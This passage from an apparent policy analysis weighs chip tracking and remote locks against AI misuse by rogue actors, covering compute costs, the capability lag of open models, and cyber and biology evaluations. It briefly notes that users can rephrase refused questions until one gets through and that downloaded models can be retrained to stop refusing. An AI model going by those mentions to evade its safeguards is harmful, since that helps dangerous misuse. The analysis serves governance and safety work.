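Nvidia's location software does not contradict its denial, because the software runs on top of the chip and customers knowingly install it. The Center for AI Safety similarly argues that a location check is not a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden and undocumented. The check would use software that the owner can see and control, and it would communicate over channels that Nvidia already uses for attestation.

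This addresses the charge of secrecy better than it addresses China's concern about future updates. Nvidia can change the firmware, and an American law could require it to make particular changes. A Chinese customer might examine today's version and find no lock, but it would have to examine every later version too. It could refuse new firmware, but then it would go without security fixes and new features.

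The Center for AI Safety says that the Chip Security Act "prohibits these vulnerabilities", but the clause it quotes from an earlier text is narrower. Under that clause, nothing in the act requires a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working in certain places). The department could not use the act to demand a lock, but a later law could require one, and Foster is already planning such a law.

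In July, Beijing also criticized the wider legislation in response to the plan to put the three bills into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials have commercial reasons to encourage distrust of Nvidia, since it helps Huawei sell more chips. But their worry is also reasonable, because Alibaba's Zhangbei site depends on H20s. An American government that wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI project could use a working shutdown command to disable the site without a missile or a break-in.

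### Who would control a lock

Supporters of remote locks can point out that a location report doesn't stop a smuggled chip from running once it has reached the buyer. The government can only investigate the seller. A lock would remove most of the chip's value, so buyers would pay less for smuggled chips and fewer people would risk smuggling them.

Whoever controlled the lock could also disable lawful chips. An intruder might steal the signing keys, an employee might misuse them, or a government might cut off an ally during a trade dispute. Saboteurs targeting American data centers currently need a separate way into each differently built site, but a lock shared by every new chip would give them one way to reach them all.

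Suppose smugglers divert 3% of all chips, about the share in Epoch AI's median estimate, and a lock disables every one of them. If someone hijacked the lock and stopped the other 97% for 30 days, lawful owners would lose computing equal to 8% of the world's total for the year. By this rough calculation, the lock would on average prevent more unlawful computing than the lawful computing lost to hijackings, as long as the chance of a hijacking is below about 38% a year.

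That makes the lock look safer than it is, because a hijacker could wait for the worst moment, such as a war, and shut down hospital and military systems as well as chatbots. The calculation also assumes that no smuggler ever defeats the lock. In the lock's favor, a smuggled chip that helped someone build a biological weapon could do far more harm than its share of computing power suggests.

Engineers could reduce the danger, though not remove it, by requiring several independent organizations to approve a shutdown, making licences last long enough for owners to appeal, or letting different authorities license different groups of chips. Each safeguard would make the lock slower or easier to evade. China would still have little reason to trust the lock unless a Chinese organization could veto a shutdown, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a veto over chips it believed had been smuggled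 into China.

Against commercial smuggling, location reporting alone may provide much of the benefit of remote locks at far less risk. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a cloud company that loses track of them, and most such companies need the next generation of chips to stay in business. That threat would do little to deter a terrorist group that needs a few servers only once. If such a group obtained the chips, a lock might be the only one of these features that could stop it from using them.

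## Whether chip control keeps dangerous AI from rogue actors

A terrorist group can't build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, however much it knows, but it may be able to run a dangerous AI model with only a few chips.

### Chips and enriched uranium

Chips are most like uranium in how they are produced. Making advanced chips, like enriching uranium, takes rare equipment and skills, and very few companies can do it. Hendrycks and colleagues also liken the compute behind a model to the fissile material in a bomb, because more of either gives a more powerful result. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and benchmark scores.

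Once AI chips are sold, they have much less in common with uranium. Most nuclear power plants use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, so a country can have nuclear power without having bomb material. AI chips have no such civilian grade. The same H200 can run a homework helper or a model that gives advice on pathogens, and companies rent these chips by the hour to customers in other countries.

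Chip inspectors would also be looking for a much smaller share of the world's total than uranium inspectors are. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb. The world has roughly 1,200 tonnes, so one bomb's worth is about one part in 50,000. The 32 H100s that can run one of the best freely available models are about one part in 600,000 of the AI compute sold worldwide.

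The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a trained model is a file that can be copied. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but one training run can supply any number of users. An inventory would not reveal that a thief had copied the file, because the original would still be there.

In one respect, chips are easier to control than uranium, which lasts for millions of years. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so anyone relying on smugglers has to keep buying more.

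### The cost of running a model and of training one

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Memory largely determines how many chips the model needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 of them, and the model needs more memory for its calculations. Hyperstack used 32 H100s. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, software for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on 16 H200s.

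GLM-5.3, an August 2026 model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), needs less hardware. An NVIDIA recipe runs each copy on eight H200s. GMI Cloud, another rental company, advertises H200s at $2.60 an hour.

| Model and chips | Rent per hour | Rent per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 32 H100s | $64 | $46,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 H200s | $42 | $30,000 |
| GLM-5.3 on 8 H200s | $21 | $15,000 |

A small group could afford any of these. Buying the chips costs more, around $670,000 for eight B300s and their server at the hardware prices Tom's Hardware gives for Blackwell data centers. The group might not need chips at all, because GMI Cloud counts ten companies that sell access over the internet to GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the series.

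Training takes far more compute. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute; Epoch AI labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as before, and rents for $2 an hour. The last column gives each model's score on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

| Model | Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent | Score |
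|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6,700 | $29 million | 126 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 | $690 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 21,000 | $91 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,900 | $8 million | 148 |

Training even the smaller Kimi K2.5 would take more than 14 years on the 32 H100s that run Kimi K3, so training is out of reach for a group with a few servers. The cost of renting chips for training also excludes spending on researchers, data and failed experiments.

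The table also weakens the claim that compute determines capability. Kimi K2.5 scored far above GPT-4 with about a quarter of its compute, and about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one-eightieth of its compute. More compute still helps a developer at any given time, but later developers can reach the same level with much less. A chip limit that keeps a pariah state from training a model at a given level this year may not do so in three years.

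### How far open models trail the frontier

Rogue actors don't need to train a model if someone else publishes one. In 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed models, depending on the test.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares GLM-5.2, released in June, with earlier closed models. So does *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average for general capability and a newer cyber figure.

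| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Leading open models, general capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

UK AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to have narrowed by summer. Epoch AI's October figure is larger, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. UK AISI also warns that open developers may not match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

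### What recent tests show

In July 2026, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten tries. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

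The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gives it initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the hardest challenges.

Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If a freely available model can do this, defenders have less time to distribute a fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

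The evidence on biology is less direct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI was measuring willingness to answer and did not check whether the answers were correct. On a broader exam of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly below GPT-5.5's 95%. However, nearly every leading model now does well on this exam.

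Closed models give an idea of what open models may later be able to do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to selected organizations in June 2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on all four of the nonprofit's tests of biological knowledge. If the four-to-seven-month lag in UK AISI's cyber results also held in biology, an open model of similar ability would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. That is only an extrapolation, since UK AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities.

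To turn expert knowledge into a weapon, a terrorist group would also need laboratory skills and materials. SecureBio found that people still had to make up for GPT-5.6 Sol's limited judgment. But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government testers now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

### Protecting weights and policing services

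Chip control does little to stop a small group from using a model it can download, so Hendrycks and colleagues also call for protecting model weights and putting safeguards on AI services.

They want model weights secured well enough to stop a well-funded terrorist organization or an employee who believes AI should be free for everyone, but they don't aim to keep out a superpower's spies. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would hurt the companies more than it helped. They also consider public release worse than theft by a rival state, because terrorists can use a published model and nobody can recall it.

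This seems right about the immediate danger, but a stolen model can spread further. If two governments hold the weights, a leak from either can give rogue actors the model, and the first government has no control over the second's security.

The value of stolen weights to a rogue actor depends on what is already public. As long as open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a group can wait and download something similar. If developers stop publishing their most dangerous models, theft becomes more attractive, so any limit on open release would have to come with better security.

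Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a limit, an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, which would require developers to test for this before release. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 on gpt-oss, its own open-weight model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, an existing closed model that OpenAI rated below its high-risk threshold for biology. But by January 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had roughly matched o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss did not describe open models for long.

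Governments have not closed this gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks does not yet seem to cover open models. The article also supports openness with the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Limiting models' knowledge of virology would preserve most of that benefit, since defending a network does not require knowledge of biological viruses.

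A company that keeps its weights private can refuse requests, check who its customers are and ban those who misuse the model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of SecureBio's high-risk biology questions, while the best systems refuse over 90%. A determined user could rephrase a question until one version got through, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes a September 2026 case in which a company cut users off.

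The owner of a downloaded copy faces no such monitoring and can usually retrain the model not to refuse. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this effective for models that work with proteins, although further training may restore the ability that filtering removed. Such specialized models are usually open and much smaller than chatbots, so chip control affects them even less.

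### What chip tracking can still limit

Chip tracking can still limit how much AI a rogue actor uses. Anyone can copy a published model for free, but running each copy requires chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

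Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes 32 H100s, so a group with 64 could run two copies, while a state with 100,000 could run about 3,000. Each copy can handle many conversations at once, but the state would still have far more capacity. This difference matters most for hacking, because an unreliable model can succeed through repeated attempts. If Kimi K3 has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into each weakly defended network, an attacker needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Attacking thousands of companies takes a great deal of compute, but getting advice about a pathogen may take only one copy running for a few days.

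New training is also easier to limit, particularly for a pariah state. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 within a year would take about 460 H100s, or 58 eight-chip servers, and a purchase that large has a reasonable chance of showing up in a register. Improving an existing model may take fewer chips. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying all of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training of the model underlying GLM-5.2. A state that started from published weights could therefore skip the stage that takes the most compute.

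Rogue actors can avoid much of this control by renting chips, because a register doesn't show who is using a chip. The American threshold for remote access by Chinese customers is about 760 H100s, more than 20 times the number needed to run one copy of Kimi K3. To stop a terrorist group from renting enough chips to run the model, cloud companies would have to check the identity of much smaller customers, which could burden thousands of ordinary businesses.

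Chip tracking may also delay rogue actors only briefly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If open models that need a server trail the best closed models by four to seven months, and models that run on a home computer trail by a year or less, controls on data-center chips delay a small user by at most five to eight months. This estimate combines different measures, and the consumer figure is more than a year old. But no government proposes to register every gaming computer, so the delay ends once a comparable model can run on one.

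### Restraining a rival and stopping terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues also support nonproliferation because deterrence depends on states with large numbers of chips responding sensibly to threats. It would work badly if a reckless regime acquired enough chips for a major project. Chip tracking is much better suited to preventing this than to finding one terrorist's server.

Deterrence could also help keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. Open models trail the most advanced closed ones, so if mutual threats of sabotage slowed the leading laboratories, they would also delay the release of models that terrorists could download. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low if threats of sabotage restrain AI, and high if governments leave developers mostly alone. The low rating depends on the threats working, which is far from certain.

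Shared chip records could support deterrence. A government that knew how many chips its rival owned, and roughly where, could rule out some imagined secret projects, which estimates from satellite images can't do. But the records would be equally useful to a saboteur, because an inventory precise enough to reveal a missing server also shows which buildings to attack. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged the locations of missiles and bombers until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both could accept this partly because their submarines would survive an attack. AI projects have no equivalent backup, so a state expecting sabotage has good reason to keep its records vague.

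Export controls aimed at China add to this reluctance. They are meant to reduce the number of advanced chips that Chinese companies own, whereas a control aimed at terrorists could let Alibaba buy as many as it liked, as long as it accounted for every one. China would have to reveal its smuggled chips to give a complete inventory, and an inventory without them would miss the chips most likely to reach a rogue buyer. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, enough to run about 20,000 copies of Kimi K3.

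The controls may also encourage the release of open models. A Chinese company that lacks the chips to serve all its customers can still spread its model by releasing it for foreign companies to run. Chinese developers have other reasons to publish, such as winning users from American competitors, so selling them more chips might not change their behavior. Still, restricting chips in China may not always reduce what terrorists can obtain.

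A licence to buy chips legally can require the buyer to keep records and admit inspectors, which a smuggler's customer will never do, but every licensed chip also adds to a rival's computing power. A government that fears Chinese superintelligence more than terrorism will probably accept a black market as a consequence of restricting legal sales.

### Precedents for cooperation between adversaries

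Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China might safeguard its chips for the same reason Russia safeguarded its uranium. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, nuclear and chemical weapons were at risk of theft across its former territory. Under the Nunn–Lugar program, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many of them. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

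The program shows that former enemies can protect dangerous material together, even when it belongs to only one of them. But Russia was short of money and wanted the help, whereas China can pay for its own guards and databases, and the United States is trying to reduce China's supply of chips. Relations between Russia and the United States also mattered, and Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 as they worsened.

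The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better precedent for cooperation during a rivalry. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other governments formed the group and agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. The two rivals cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons even though Washington and its allies were restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc through a separate body, CoCom.

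The two Cold War bodies mostly dealt with different goods, so the Soviet Union could discuss reactor exports without revealing how many Western computers it had smuggled in. An AI arrangement would lack this advantage because one list of chips would serve both purposes.

Controls by such groups have made weapons harder to obtain, but not impossible. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes from such weapons rare. Yet Japan was a member of the group when the cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed people there with it in 1994 and 1995. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan also sold nuclear technology to several countries through middlemen, much as chip smugglers use front companies.

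China's account of the September 2026 summit mentions working together to prevent misuse, which could include keeping chips from terrorists but does not commit Beijing to any particular safeguard. China's accusations about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip suggest that it would resist an American tracking system. Beijing might find it easier to keep its own register of chips and tell other governments only when some went missing, as a state can report stolen nuclear material without revealing where it keeps the rest. The United States would then have to trust the register without being able to check it.

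China's position could change as its chip industry grows. The Soviet Union had nuclear technology to sell, so its participation made the suppliers' rules more effective. Huawei still makes far fewer advanced chips than American companies sell. If it began exporting them in large numbers, a register that covered only American designs would miss a growing share of the world's supply, and China would have its own foreign buyers to check.
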